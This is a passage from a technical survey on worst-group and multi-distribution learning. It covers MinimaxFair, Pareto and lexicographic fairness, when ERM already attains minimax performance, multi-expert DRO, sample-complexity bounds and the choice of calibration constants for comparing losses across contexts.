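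The argument can fail for neural networks for two reasons. Gradient descent may settle in a poor local minimum, so $b$ need not shrink. Averaging the parameters of two good networks can also produce a bad one, as with the two perfect models whose midpoint always outputs zero. For networks, Sagawa and colleagues provide experiments instead of a theorem. In their comparison with fixed reweighting, they kept the model from the training epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy instead of using an averaged model.

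When the losses are convex, the weights averaged over training also approach a solution of the dual problem, so the game can be used to find the fixed weights that the first position relies on.

### A learner and a regulator

Diana and colleagues avoid averaging parameters by keeping every model. In each round of their algorithm, MinimaxFair, a "learner" fully trains a model on the current weights, and a "regulator" multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of a step size times that group's loss. The initial weights are the groups' shares of the population, so the first model is the ERM model. The output is a randomised model that picks one of the $T$ trained models with equal probability.

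The three models A, B and C from earlier show what this does without convexity. If context 1 supplies 80% of the data and the step size is 1, the learner picks A for three rounds while the regulator raises the weight on context 2 from 0.20 to 0.60. The learner then picks C, the regulator shifts weight back towards context 1, and the learner alternates between A and C from there. After 100 rounds, it has picked A 51 times, C 49 times and B never, so the randomised model has expected losses of 0.394 in context 1 and 0.406 in context 2. A developer who kept only the last model would have C, with a loss of 0.70 in context 1.

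If losses lie between 0 and 1, $T = \ln K/(2\epsilon^2)$ rounds bring the randomised model's worst-case loss within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable. For four groups and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is about 6,900 complete training runs. The total grows slowly with the number of groups, reaching about 23,000 for 100 groups.

The theorem does not require convexity, but it assumes the learner finds the exact minimum in every round. Linear regression meets this assumption because weighted least squares has an exact solution. In that case the developer can also average the models' coefficients and ship one model, whose squared error in each group is no higher than the randomised model's expected error. No efficient method exactly minimises the number of classification errors. For classifiers, Diana and colleagues therefore train on a convex substitute and call the algorithm a "principled heuristic".

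In their relaxed version, where every group's loss must stay at or below a common bound $\gamma$, the learner minimises

$$\sum_k (p_k + \lambda_k) L_k$$

where $p_k$ is the group's share of the population and $\lambda_k$ starts at zero. After each round, the regulator adds a step size times $L_k - \gamma$ to $\lambda_k$, but never lets it fall below zero. A group that stays under the bound therefore counts only for its share of the population. By running the algorithm for a range of bounds, a developer can see how much overall accuracy each improvement for the worst group costs.

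Diana and colleagues prove that this version needs at most $(1 + 2K\epsilon^2)^2/(4\epsilon^6)$ rounds to bring both the overall error and the bound within $\epsilon$. With four groups and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 291,600 training runs, compared with 70 for MinimaxFair.

### When equal losses help nobody

Diana and colleagues used six datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Groups | Quantity to predict |
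|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,594 | Race | Violent crime rate |
| Bike | 8,760 | Season | Bikes rented per hour in Seoul |
| COMPAS | 4,904 | Race and sex | Reoffending within two years |
| Marketing | 45,211 | Job | Whether a bank customer takes a term deposit |
| Student | 395 | Sex | Final grade |
| Internet Traffic | 50,790 | Protocol | Whether a connection is legitimate |

On the crime data, where communities are grouped by their largest racial group, MinimaxFair brought the largest group error down to just under 0.02. Three groups ended with nearly equal errors, and the mostly white communities had a slightly lower one. Ties like this are normal because, as long as one group's loss is above all the others, the regulator can usually reduce it by giving up a little accuracy on another group.

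The comparison with equal error rates was clearest on the bike data. Compared with the minimax model, the equal-error model raised the errors for winter and autumn to the level of the worst seasons and did not lower the error for any season.

On COMPAS, the minimax model's group errors ranged from about 0.295 to 0.325, while the equal-error model had errors of 0.38 to 0.39 for every group. Diana and colleagues point out that one can equalize the errors at 0.325 by starting from the minimax model and adding deliberate mistakes for the groups with lower error. The equal-error model's additional error of 0.06 or so comes from the equal-error method and the models it had to choose from. These comparisons use training data.

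The relaxed version is useful when the worst-case requirement alone has a trivial solution. On COMPAS, a false positive is a person who is predicted to reoffend but does not. A model that never predicts reoffending has no false positives in any group, but its overall error is 0.44. Allowing a false positive rate of 5% in every group lowers the overall error to 0.39. The model with the lowest overall error has a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group.

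### Choosing among minimax models

When several models tie for the best worst-case loss, *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro) requires the chosen one to be Pareto optimal, a condition it calls "no unnecessary harm".

Martinez and colleagues prove that their solution does at least as well for every group as any model with equal losses across groups. With two groups, the Pareto-optimal model with the smallest gap between the losses is also the minimax one. With three groups, minimizing the gap can conflict with minimizing the largest loss. Suppose one Pareto-optimal model has losses of 0.10, 0.29 and 0.30, and another has 0.20, 0.20 and 0.32. The second has a smaller gap between its highest and lowest losses (0.12 instead of 0.20) but a larger maximum loss (0.32 instead of 0.30).

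*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) develops a stricter rule, which minimises the worst loss, then the second-worst loss among the models that tie, and so on. If the losses are strictly convex, only one model minimises the worst loss. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) proves this uniqueness for a related objective, in which each group's score is the share of its possible improvement that the model achieves.

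The algorithm in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* trains a model with some weighting of the groups, shifts weight towards the groups whose losses are at or above the lowest worst-case loss found so far, and retrains. It returns a single model, the one with the lowest worst-case loss.

This helped much more on some datasets than on others. When the task was to predict from intensive care notes whether a patient would die, accuracy for the worst of eight groups rose from 19.0% with ordinary training to 72.6%, while overall accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.2%. Sampling all groups equally raised the worst group's accuracy to 66.8%. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, logistic regression's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.0% for men, the group it predicted less well.

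### When ordinary training is already minimax

The small gain on Adult fits an objection that Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) raise in *OxonFair*, which presents a toolkit for enforcing fairness. They observe that with expressive models, such as boosted trees and deep networks, minimax methods return solutions indistinguishable from those of ERM unless the groups depend on the label.

*When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* (Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two conditions, the model with the lowest average loss (the ERM model) also has the lowest worst-group loss of any available model. The input features must reveal which group an example belongs to, and for any two available models, the model that uses one for a given group and the other for everyone else must also be available. Suppose the ERM model has a loss of 0.30 on women,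 while another available model achieves 0.25. Using the second model for women and the ERM model for everyone else would lower the average loss, which contradicts the ERM model having the lowest average. The ERM model must therefore be the best available for every group, so reweighting the groups cannot improve on it.

Deep decision trees and large neural networks can combine models in this way, but linear models generally can't. Diana and colleagues included group labels in the inputs but mainly used linear models, so minimax training could still trade accuracy on other groups for accuracy on the worst-off group.

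ERM can also be minimax when the features don't reveal the group. If the group adds no information about the answer once the features are known, the same prediction is best for every group, and a sufficiently expressive model will learn it. The groups' losses may still differ, because some groups can be harder to predict than others.

Both routes fail if the label is part of the group's definition. The features can't fully reveal the label, or the task would already be solved, and the label obviously says more about the answer. This explains the large gain on the intensive-care data, where the groups combined age and ethnicity with whether the patient died. It also applies to Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, whose groups all pair a label with another attribute. (A network that fits every training example perfectly makes the two objectives coincide there too, which is why Sagawa and colleagues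 needed strong regularisation or early stopping.)

Delaney and colleagues show the difference on Adult by crossing sex with income. With boosted trees, the accuracies on test data were:

| Method | Worst accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.6% | 86.6% |
| Minimax training | 77.9% | 84.1% |
| OxonFair | 80.5% | 84.6% |

OxonFair uses validation data to choose a separate decision threshold for each sex, without retraining the model. Here, adjusting a finished model worked better than training one with the two-player game.

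Singh and colleagues tested their theorem on 36 combinations of datasets and groups, comparing ERM with Diana and colleagues' algorithm for five kinds of model. On test data, ERM's worst-group accuracy was no more than one percentage point below the algorithm's for any of the five. On training data, the two methods matched within that margin for decision trees of depth 8 and depth 4, but Singh and colleagues couldn't confirm a match at depth 2, as expected when the models are too simple to splice.

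But ERM also passes a non-inferiority test if the minimax method trains badly. Some minimax neural networks had markedly low accuracy, and Singh and colleagues suggest the lack of a convergence guarantee may be the reason. To save computation, they also limited these networks to 200 rounds, compared with 10,000 for the other models. The neural network results are therefore weak evidence about how well a better minimax method would do.

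The theorem suggests comparing the ERM model's loss on each context with that of a separate model of the same kind trained only on that context. If the ERM model's loss is nearly as low in every context, no reweighting can gain much on the training data. A large gap means either that better weights would help or that one model can't serve all the contexts well.

### Several classifiers instead of one

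Jeong, Kahng and Kim (2025), in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that a single classifier is too restrictive when contexts call for different decision rules. Their method, MEDRO, keeps one shared network for extracting features but adds a separate output layer, or expert, for each context. Let $L_{ij}$ be the loss of expert $i$ on context $j$. Training minimises

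$$\sum_i L_{ii} + c\,\max_{i,j} L_{ij}$$

The sum trains each expert for its own context, and the maximum, scaled by a coefficient $c$, penalises the worst pairing of expert and context. The algorithm handles the maximum as group DRO does, but with $K^2$ weights instead of $K$. The context isn't identified when the model is in use, so the model either averages the experts' outputs or uses a small gating network to weight them according to the input.

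On SubpopBench, a collection of eight datasets, the average worst-group accuracies were:

| Method | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 57.6% |
| Group DRO | 67.4% |
| Group DRO with several output layers | 67.8% |
| ReWeight (fixed weights) | 68.7% |
| MEDRO, averaging the experts | 69.5% |
| MEDRO with gating | 70.0% |

Jeong and colleagues included the third row as a control. Adding output layers without changing the objective gained only 0.4 points, so most of MEDRO's improvement comes from how it trains the experts. Fixed weights also did better on average than group DRO, despite the theoretical case for adjusting them.

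These results give only weak support to the idea that using one classifier is the limiting factor. The maximum in MEDRO's objective requires every expert to work in every context, so the objective's value can't fall below the best worst-case loss of a single classifier on the same kind of network. When the output layers are linear, averaging their outputs gives the same predictions as one linear layer with averaged weights, so the averaged version of MEDRO is a single classifier that group DRO could in principle have found.

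Another experiment on Waterbirds suggests that letting the experts differ helps training. As Jeong and colleagues increased a penalty on differences between the experts, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.9%, close to group DRO's 84.1%. But only the gating network applies different decision rules to different inputs. It added half a point on SubpopBench, and training it required validation data with known context labels.

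## How much data a guarantee over many distributions costs

Guaranteeing a low error rate in 50 contexts can take less than 50 times as much data as guaranteeing it in one. If the developer can decide during training where to collect the next examples, the number of examples needed to learn the task and the number needed to cover the contexts add instead of multiplying. Two papers independently proved this in 2023 for yes-or-no predictors of limited flexibility. However, their algorithms return randomised models, and turning such a model into a single predictor can be computationally infeasible.

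### The problem and its naive solution

In multi-distribution learning, a learner can draw labelled examples from $k$ unknown distributions $D_1, \dots, D_k$, one for each context. It also has a fixed class $\mathcal{H}$ of predictors that answer yes or no to any input. The loss $L_i(h)$ is the error rate of predictor $h$ in context $i$, and the best worst-case loss in the class is

$$\mathrm{OPT} = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \max_i L_i(h)$$

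With high probability, the learner must return a model whose error rate is at most $\mathrm{OPT} + \varepsilon$ in every context. Its sample complexity is the total number of examples it draws. Since $\mathrm{OPT}$ is the worst error rate across contexts for the best predictor in the class, the guarantee doesn't ensure that the model's error rate stays below a fixed threshold. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a developer who needs an error rate of at most 10% in every context can rely on the guarantee only if some predictor in the class has an error rate of at most 5% in every context.

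A flexible class needs more data, because it contains more predictors that fit a small sample by chance. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some predictor in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Rules of the form "yes if the number is above $c$" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule labels the smaller of two numbers yes and the larger no. A linear classifier with 99 input features and a constant term has VC dimension 100.

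With one distribution, learning takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples. The square comes from sampling error, since distinguishing an error rate of 25% from one of 30% takes on the order of $1/0.05^2 = 400$ examples. For $k$ distributions, the naive method collects $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples from each and chooses the predictor with the lowest worst-case error on them, which takes on the order of $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples in total. The best algorithms need only about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$.

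For $d = 100$, $k = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the naive method takes 2,000,000 examples and the best algorithms take 60,000. A single context would take 40,000. Each additional context adds 400 examples with the best algorithms, compared with 40,000 with the naive method.

### Why it pays to sample in rounds

The naive method draws as many examples from every context as the hardest one needs. A construction in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* shows how much data this can waste. Suppose there are 100 distributions, and examples from one reveal nothing about the others. One distribution takes 10,000 examples to learn, ten take 1,000 each, and the other 89 take 100 each. The learner doesn't know in advance how many examples each distribution needs, but after each round of sampling it can tell which ones it has learned.

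| Plan | Examples drawn | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 10,000 from each of the 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Two rounds | 1,000 from each of the 100, then 10,000 from the one left | 110,000 |
| Three rounds | 100 from each of the 100, then 1,000 from each of the 11 left, then 10,000 from the last | 31,000 |

Real contexts usually overlap, which allows further savings because an example from one hospital also helps with the next.

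### Collaborative learning with a perfect predictor

The theory began with the realisable case, in which some predictor in the class makes no errors in any context. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017), in *Collaborative PAC Learning*, imagine $k$ hospitals with different patients that want to predict the same disease. Their simplest algorithm lets each hospital have its own classifier:

1. Train a classifier on an equal mixture of the hospitals' data until its average error is at most $\varepsilon/4$. Its error can then exceed $\varepsilon/2$ in at most half of the hospitals.
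2. Test the classifier on a small new sample from each hospital, and give it to the hospitals where it does well.
3. Repeat with the remaining hospitals.

At least half of the hospitals drop out in each round, so 50 hospitals need at most six rounds.

If all the hospitals must share one classifier, a majority vote among these classifiers may fail, because the later ones can do badly in hospitals that dropped out early. Blum and colleagues therefore keep sampling from every hospital and make sure at least 60% of the classifiers are good in each one. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the classifiers are wrong. At most 40% are bad, so at least a sixth of the good ones must be wrong. The vote's error rate is therefore at most six times that of the good classifiers, and training those to a stricter standard compensates for the increase.

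Up to logarithmic factors, this takes $(d+k)/\varepsilon$ examples, or 3,000 in the running example, against 100,000 for learning from each hospital separately. The number of examples grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$ because a single mistake rules out a predictor as the perfect one. Blum and colleagues also prove that estimating the error of every predictor in every hospital would take about $k$ times as many examples as learning from a single hospital. Their algorithm avoids this because it tests only the few classifiers it trains.

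### Finite classes without a perfect predictor

*On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption of a perfect predictor. It uses the game between a learner and a set of context weights. The learner's update needs only one example from the current mixture, because that example shows which predictors in the class get it right. Updating the weights takes one example from each of the $k$ contexts, but the algorithm can use the same $k$ examples for the next $k$ steps. A block of $k$ steps therefore uses $2k$ examples, an average of two per step.

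For a finite class of $|\mathcal{H}|$ predictors, this requires on the order of $(\log|\mathcal{H}| + k\log k)/\varepsilon^2$ samples at a fixed probability of failure. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in general. For convex losses, a version of the method returns a single model, as group DRO does with averaged parameters.

They also adapted the idea to neural networks trained on fixed datasets. Their method draws more examples from contexts with higher weights, whereas group DRO rescales the losses by those weights. With standard training settings, worst-group accuracy rose from 76.9% to 86.4% on Waterbirds, from 41.7% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.6% to 70.3% on MultiNLI. The method beat group DRO in seven of eight comparisons, but on MultiNLI with early stopping it reached only 43.1%, against 77.7% for group DRO. Since both methods used the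 same data, these experiments don't test whether the method needs fewer examples.

### The open problem and its two solutions

Most classes of interest, such as linear classifiers, are infinite. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, asked whether such a class, with VC dimension $d$, also has a cost of about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$. The known bounds were:

| Method or bound | Order of cost | Running example |
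|---|---|---|
| Equal samples from every context | $dk/\varepsilon^2$ | 2,000,000 |
| Replace the class by a finite list | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2 + dk/\varepsilon$ | 160,000 |
| Play the game with fresh data every round | $d/\varepsilon^4 + k/\varepsilon^2$ | 16,020,000 |
| Lower bound for any method | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ | 60,000 |

Replacing the class with a finite list requires representatives that come close to every predictor in every context, and choosing them takes about $d/\varepsilon$ examples from each context. The game takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and training on $d/\varepsilon^2$ new examples in each round uses more examples than the naive method in this case. Awasthi and colleagues could already reach the target sample size if each context had its own predictor, so the difficulty was finding one model that balanced all the contexts.

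Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) solved the problem in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* by reusing the learner's training data. Their algorithm keeps one dataset, with examples from each context in proportion to the highest weight that context has had so far. In each round, the learner trains on this dataset with the current weights. The algorithm adds examples only when some context's weight reaches at least twice its previous recorded level. It updates the weights using losses on a smaller set of fresh examples.

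The size of the dataset depends on the sum of these highest weights. If every context in turn had nearly all the weight, the sum would approach $k$ and the saving in data would disappear. Zhang and colleagues prove that the game is too short for this. At most eight contexts can have a weight of 1/8 or more at once, since the weights sum to 1. Raising a weight from 1/8 to 1/4 takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and the whole game lasts only about $(\log k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, so only a few contexts can reach a weight of 1/4. A more delicate argument covers smaller weights and shows that the sum stays within logarithmic factors of 1. The total number of samples is then $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithmic factors, and the learner needs only ordinary training on weighted data.

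*The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) instead reduces the number of rounds in the game, which grows with the square of the range of the context losses. Peng starts with an algorithm that needs $(d+k)/\varepsilon^4$ samples and runs it at the coarse accuracy $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in each round to find a model with no loss far above OPT. The algorithm can then treat very low losses as if they were only slightly below OPT, which narrows the range to about $2\sqrt\varepsilon$ and reduces the number of samples to $(d+k)/\varepsilon^3$. Using this improved algorithm for the coarse step lowers the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ to 8/3, and repeating the process lowers it to 5/2 and so on towards 2. The remaining factor grows more slowly than any power of $k/\varepsilon$, but faster than the logarithms in the other solution. Zhang and colleagues note that Peng's method can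 take exponential computing time.

Collecting data in many small rounds is slow if each round means going back to the hospitals. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm may use on the order of $(\log k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, about 1,600 in the running example. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff* needs the same total number of samples but only about $\sqrt{k}$ rounds, up to logarithms, or about 7 in the example if logarithms are ignored. In the realisable case, three rounds are enough to reduce the main term in the sample count from $dk/\varepsilon$ to about $d\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon$.

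These formulas leave out large constants, so none of them gives a practical sample size. With the settings in Zhang and colleagues' proof and a 5% chance of failure, the first round alone would draw about 35 trillion examples in the running example. For a finite class of $2^{100}$ predictors and the same $k$ and $\varepsilon$, a textbook calculation shows that 3.1 million naively collected examples are enough to guarantee the result, while Haghtalab and colleagues' adaptive algorithm uses 366 million. With its stated constants, the algorithm needs fewer examples than naive collection only if there are more than 324 contexts, however large the class. The proofs use generous constants, so much smaller samples may suffice in practice, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

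### From a randomised model to a single predictor

Both solutions to the open problem return a randomised model and bound only its expected error. A single draw can do much worse, as with the coin toss between models A and C. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Suppose there are 50 contexts, each consisting of one input, and 50 predictors, each wrong on a different input. A predictor drawn at random has an expected error of 2% in every context, but each predictor is always wrong in one of them.

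Zhang and colleagues prove that restricting the output to a single predictor from the original class raises the amount of data needed back to order $dk/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. A majority vote, which may lie outside the class, fixes the 50-input example because 49 of the 50 predictors are right on each input. In general, though, the vote can have twice the randomised model's error, so Haghtalab and colleagues guarantee only that its error is at most $2\,\mathrm{OPT} + \varepsilon$, which is 45% if OPT is 20% and $\varepsilon$ is 5%.

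Larsen and colleagues prove that no efficient method can close this gap in general, assuming that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems efficiently. Their proof uses pairs of contexts that contain the same group of inputs, with the correct answer always "yes" in one context and always "no" in the other. A predictor that outputs "yes" for 70% of the group has an error of 30% in one context and 70% in the other, so it must output "yes" for exactly half to keep both errors at 50%. Tossing a coin for each query achieves 50% error in expectation for any number of groups. To match this, a deterministic predictor has to split every group evenly, and when the groups overlap, even approximating such a split is NP-hard. The problem remains hard even with exact knowledge of all the distributions, so more data would not help.

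The proof depends on contexts that disagree about the correct answer to the same input. If the probability of each answer, given the input, is the same in every context, Larsen and colleagues can efficiently convert a randomised model into a deterministic one. For each possible input, they draw one predictor from the randomised model and always use its answer for that input. The effects of these random draws average out over many inputs, so the error in every context comes close to its expected value. Inputs that make up a large share of some context need separate treatment, as in the example where each context has only one input. The conversion assumes a finite set of possible inputs and adds about $k/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

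When the contexts differ only in which inputs are common, a developer can therefore ship one deterministic predictor with nearly the same error rates as the randomised model. It answers the same query the same way every time. Larsen and colleagues leave open whether a deterministic predictor is always possible with about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples if computing time is unlimited.

### Noisy labels and expensive labels

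Real data usually fall between the realisable case and the general one. Suppose all contexts share the same best classifier, but the recorded label differs from its answer with a probability that is always below some level under one half. With one distribution and a fixed noise level, learning still takes only about $d/\varepsilon$ examples. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, asked whether $k$ distributions then take about $(d+k)/\varepsilon$. They prove that the answer is no. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, any method needs at least on the order of

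$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon} + k\cdot\min\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\, \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

In the running example, this is 22,000 examples instead of the hoped-for 3,000. Learning each context separately would take 100,000. If $d$ is below $1/\varepsilon$, which is 20 here, sharing data between contexts saves essentially nothing. The bound applies even if each context may have its own classifier.

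The extra examples go to checking candidate classifiers in each context. When the best classifier makes no errors, about $1/\varepsilon = 20$ examples are enough to tell whether a candidate's error rate is near zero or above 5%. With 25% noise, the check has to distinguish 25% from 30%, which takes on the order of 400 examples. The learner can instead learn a good classifier for the context and compare the candidate with it on the same examples. The noise then largely cancels out, because the two classifiers' errors differ only where their answers do. But learning the comparison classifier takes $d/\varepsilon = 2{,}000$ examples. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that no method substantially improves on whichever of these two checks needs fewer examples, and that the learner can't avoid checking every context.

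A stricter guarantee requires the error in each context to be within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable there, when the learner doesn't know that lowest error. This adds a term of order $k\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon$, or 10,000 examples here, to the lower bound.

Sometimes inputs are plentiful and only labels are expensive, as with medical scans that a specialist must read. An active learner sees unlabelled inputs for free and chooses which labels to pay for. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, give a method that needs about

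$$\theta(d+k)\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\mathrm{OPT}^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big) + \frac{k\,\mathrm{OPT}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labels when $\varepsilon$ is below 100 times OPT. The disagreement coefficient $\theta$ measures how often predictors close to the best one disagree with each other. It is small when they disagree on only a few inputs, since the learner can then skip the labels of the rest.

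If $\theta = 2$ and OPT is 5%, this comes to about 2,200 labels in the running example. Zhang and Zhou also improve the bound for learners that can't choose labels to $(d+k)(\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$, which gives 6,000. They prove that the last term of the active bound, here 1,000 labels, is unavoidable for a learner that must return a predictor from the class. As with noisy labels, the learner still needs additional labels for every context when even the best predictor makes errors.

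### What the theory assumes

The learner needs a list of the contexts and must be able to request a new example from any of them, but many developers have only a dataset that someone else collected. Awasthi and colleagues point out that when data is collected in advance, the learner can no longer choose where to sample, so the number of examples needed goes back to $dk/\varepsilon^2$. For example, a developer training on Waterbirds can't request more images of waterbirds on land, and reweighting the existing 56 adds no information about that context.

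Access to data can also be indirect. *Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers* (Kleinberg, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies a different problem, in which a learner reconstructs one distribution over $n$ items from providers that each cover some of them. Sampling the whole distribution directly would take about $n/\varepsilon^2$ examples, but with badly overlapping providers it can take about $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. This happens when every provider's data consist mostly of the same common item, so most samples add no new information. A developer who buys data from vendors may face the same problem when trying to sample a rare context.

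The bounds also require the class to have limited capacity. The VC dimension of a neural network typically exceeds its number of parameters, so for a network with 10 million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $d/\varepsilon^2$ is at least 4 billion examples. Zhang and colleagues extend their result to Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random noise on inputs from the actual distributions. This can give a smaller bound when the data are simpler than the worst case. But the complexity bound has to hold for every mixture of the contexts, and it also gives no useful guarantee for a network that can fit random labels on its whole training set.

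## Which scale makes contexts comparable

The guarantees in the previous section allow the same error rate, OPT + ε, in every context, and one hard context can raise OPT. If one hospital's scans are so blurred that every available model misreads at least 40% of them, the guarantee permits an error rate of 40% in all the other hospitals. Minimising the maximum makes sense only if a loss of 0.40 is about equally bad in each context. If it isn't, the developer has to adjust the losses before comparing them, and the adjustment can change which model ranks best.

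### Two models on three scales

Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 0.40 in context 1 and 0.05 in context 2, and a developer must choose one of two models, X or Y, to use in both.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in contexts 1 and 2 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.43, 0.08 |
| Largest loss | **0.40** | 0.43 |
| Regrets | 0.00, 0.33 | 0.03, 0.03 |
| Largest regret | 0.33 | **0.03** |
| Excesses over thresholds of 0.45 and 0.10 | −0.05, +0.28 | −0.02, −0.02 |
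| Largest excess | +0.28 | **−0.02** |

Minimising the largest loss selects X, whose loss is 0.03 lower than Y's in context 1 but 0.30 higher in context 2. Regret is a model's loss in a context minus the lowest loss achievable there. Minimising the largest regret selects Y, and so does applying the thresholds. Minimising the average loss would also select Y unless context 1 had more than about 91% of the weight.

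Adding a constant to every model's loss in one context never changes which model has the lowest weighted average, but it can change which has the lowest maximum. Noise often adds such a constant. With squared error, measurement noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in a context's recorded answers raises every model's expected loss there by $\sigma^2$. Słowik and Bottou give the example of images from a bad camera. Minimising the largest loss then amounts to training for that camera alone, and small improvements there can greatly increase the loss everywhere else.

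Regret removes this kind of noise. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, assume that the model class contains, for each context, the function that gives the true average answer for each input. A model's regret in a context is then its mean squared distance from that function, which doesn't depend on the noise. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) reports an experiment on compressing data from several domains into a few dimensions. When the noise differed between domains, minimising the largest regret gave a lower worst-case reconstruction error than minimising the largest reconstruction error. The regret solution stayed close to the one for noiseless data.

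### Constants and weights

All three scales are cases of what Słowik and Bottou call calibrated DRO:

$$\min_\theta \max_k \big(L_k(\theta) - r_k\big)$$

The calibration constants $r_k$ are 0 for raw losses, the lowest achievable loss for regret, and $t_k$ for thresholds. Only the differences between the constants affect which model is optimal.

By their Theorem 3, if $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of any weighted average of the context losses, it is also a local minimum of the calibrated problem with constants $r_k = L_k(\theta^*)$. With these constants, $\theta^*$ has zero excess in every context, so a nearby model could do better only by having a lower loss than $\theta^*$ in every context. Its weighted average would then be lower too, which contradicts $\theta^*$ being a local minimum of that average.

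For the two parabolas, equal weights gave $x = 0.8$, with losses of 0.64 and 0.16. The same $x$ minimises the larger of $L_1 - 0.64$ and $L_2 - 0.16$. A developer who gives the two contexts equal shares of the data has therefore accepted a loss 0.48 higher in context 1, perhaps without knowing it. When the losses are convex, raising a context's weight has the same effect as lowering the constant subtracted from its loss. Weights and constants are then two ways to express the same value judgement about how much worse the model may do in one context than in another. Słowik and Bottou conclude that fighting bias can't be reduced to finding the one "unbiased" dataset.

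Without convexity, constants can select models that weights can't. In the three-model example, constants of zero select B, which no weights select. Constants of 0.10 and 0.70 select A, and swapping them selects C. The proof of Theorem 3 works for any model that no other model beats in every context at once, so suitable constants can justify any Pareto-optimal model. "Minimise the worst case" is therefore an incomplete instruction until someone chooses the constants. Słowik and Bottou suggest that constants may be easier to discuss than weights, because a developer can compare them with known reference points such as the best achievable loss.

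### Checking each context separately

No single model can have a lower expected loss in a context than the best model of the same kind for that context alone. If even that loss, $r_k^*$, is unacceptable, reweighting the data will not help. Słowik and Bottou build their practical advice around this check:

1. Identify the subpopulations at risk in the available data.
2. For each one separately, find the best performance $r_k^*$ that the chosen kind of model can reach.
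3. Decide whether these results are acceptable. If they aren't, find out why (too little data, perhaps, or an unsuitable model) and fix that first.
4. Train a single model with the $r_k^*$ as calibration constants, so that it does almost as well in each subpopulation as a dedicated model.
5. Deploy it on an experimental basis and look at the examples it handles worst. If they reveal a subpopulation missing from the list, add it and start again.

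With a threshold of 0.35 in context 1, the developer choosing between X and Y could have stopped at step 3. But passing the check doesn't ensure that one model can serve every context. In the earlier example, where "yes" is correct 90% of the time in one context and 20% in the other, dedicated models reach cross-entropy losses of 0.325 and 0.500, while the best shared model has a loss of 0.693 in both.

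The developer also has to estimate $r_k^*$, which is difficult for a small subpopulation. Słowik and Bottou suggest adding the other subpopulations' data at a reduced weight and tuning that weight on validation data from the small one. The estimate can still be too high, as in the Office-31 experiments described earlier, where one shared model beat the separate models in all three contexts. When that happens, the shared model's loss becomes the new estimate. Słowik and Bottou also warn that the shared model often needs to be larger than the best dedicated ones, since handling every subpopulation at once can be harder than handling one.

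### Five choices of constant

| Constant subtracted | What the maximum then compares | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Raw losses | Contexts of similar difficulty |
| Best achievable loss | Regrets | A good dedicated model for each context |
| Loss of a constant prediction | Explained variance, with its sign reversed | A baseline that makes sense in every context |
| $-C/\sqrt{n_k}$ | Estimated losses on new data | A value for $C$ |
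| Threshold $t_k$ | Excesses over the requirement | Someone to set the thresholds |

The fourth row is the group-size adjustment of Sagawa and colleagues, who add $C/\sqrt{n_k}$ to the training loss of a context with $n_k$ examples and tune $C$. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for a context with 56 examples and 0.03 for one with 5,600. The adjustment corrects for overfitting, since models tend to overfit small groups and their training losses then underestimate their loss on new examples. It doesn't account for how difficult a context is, so a developer can combine it with any of the other constants.

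*Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2014) uses the third row for linear regression. It sets the average outcome to zero, so a model's explained variance is how much lower its squared error is than that of always predicting zero. In one example, the outcome is $x_1 + \eta x_2$, where the inputs are independent with variance 1 and $\eta$ ranges from −4 to 6 across contexts.

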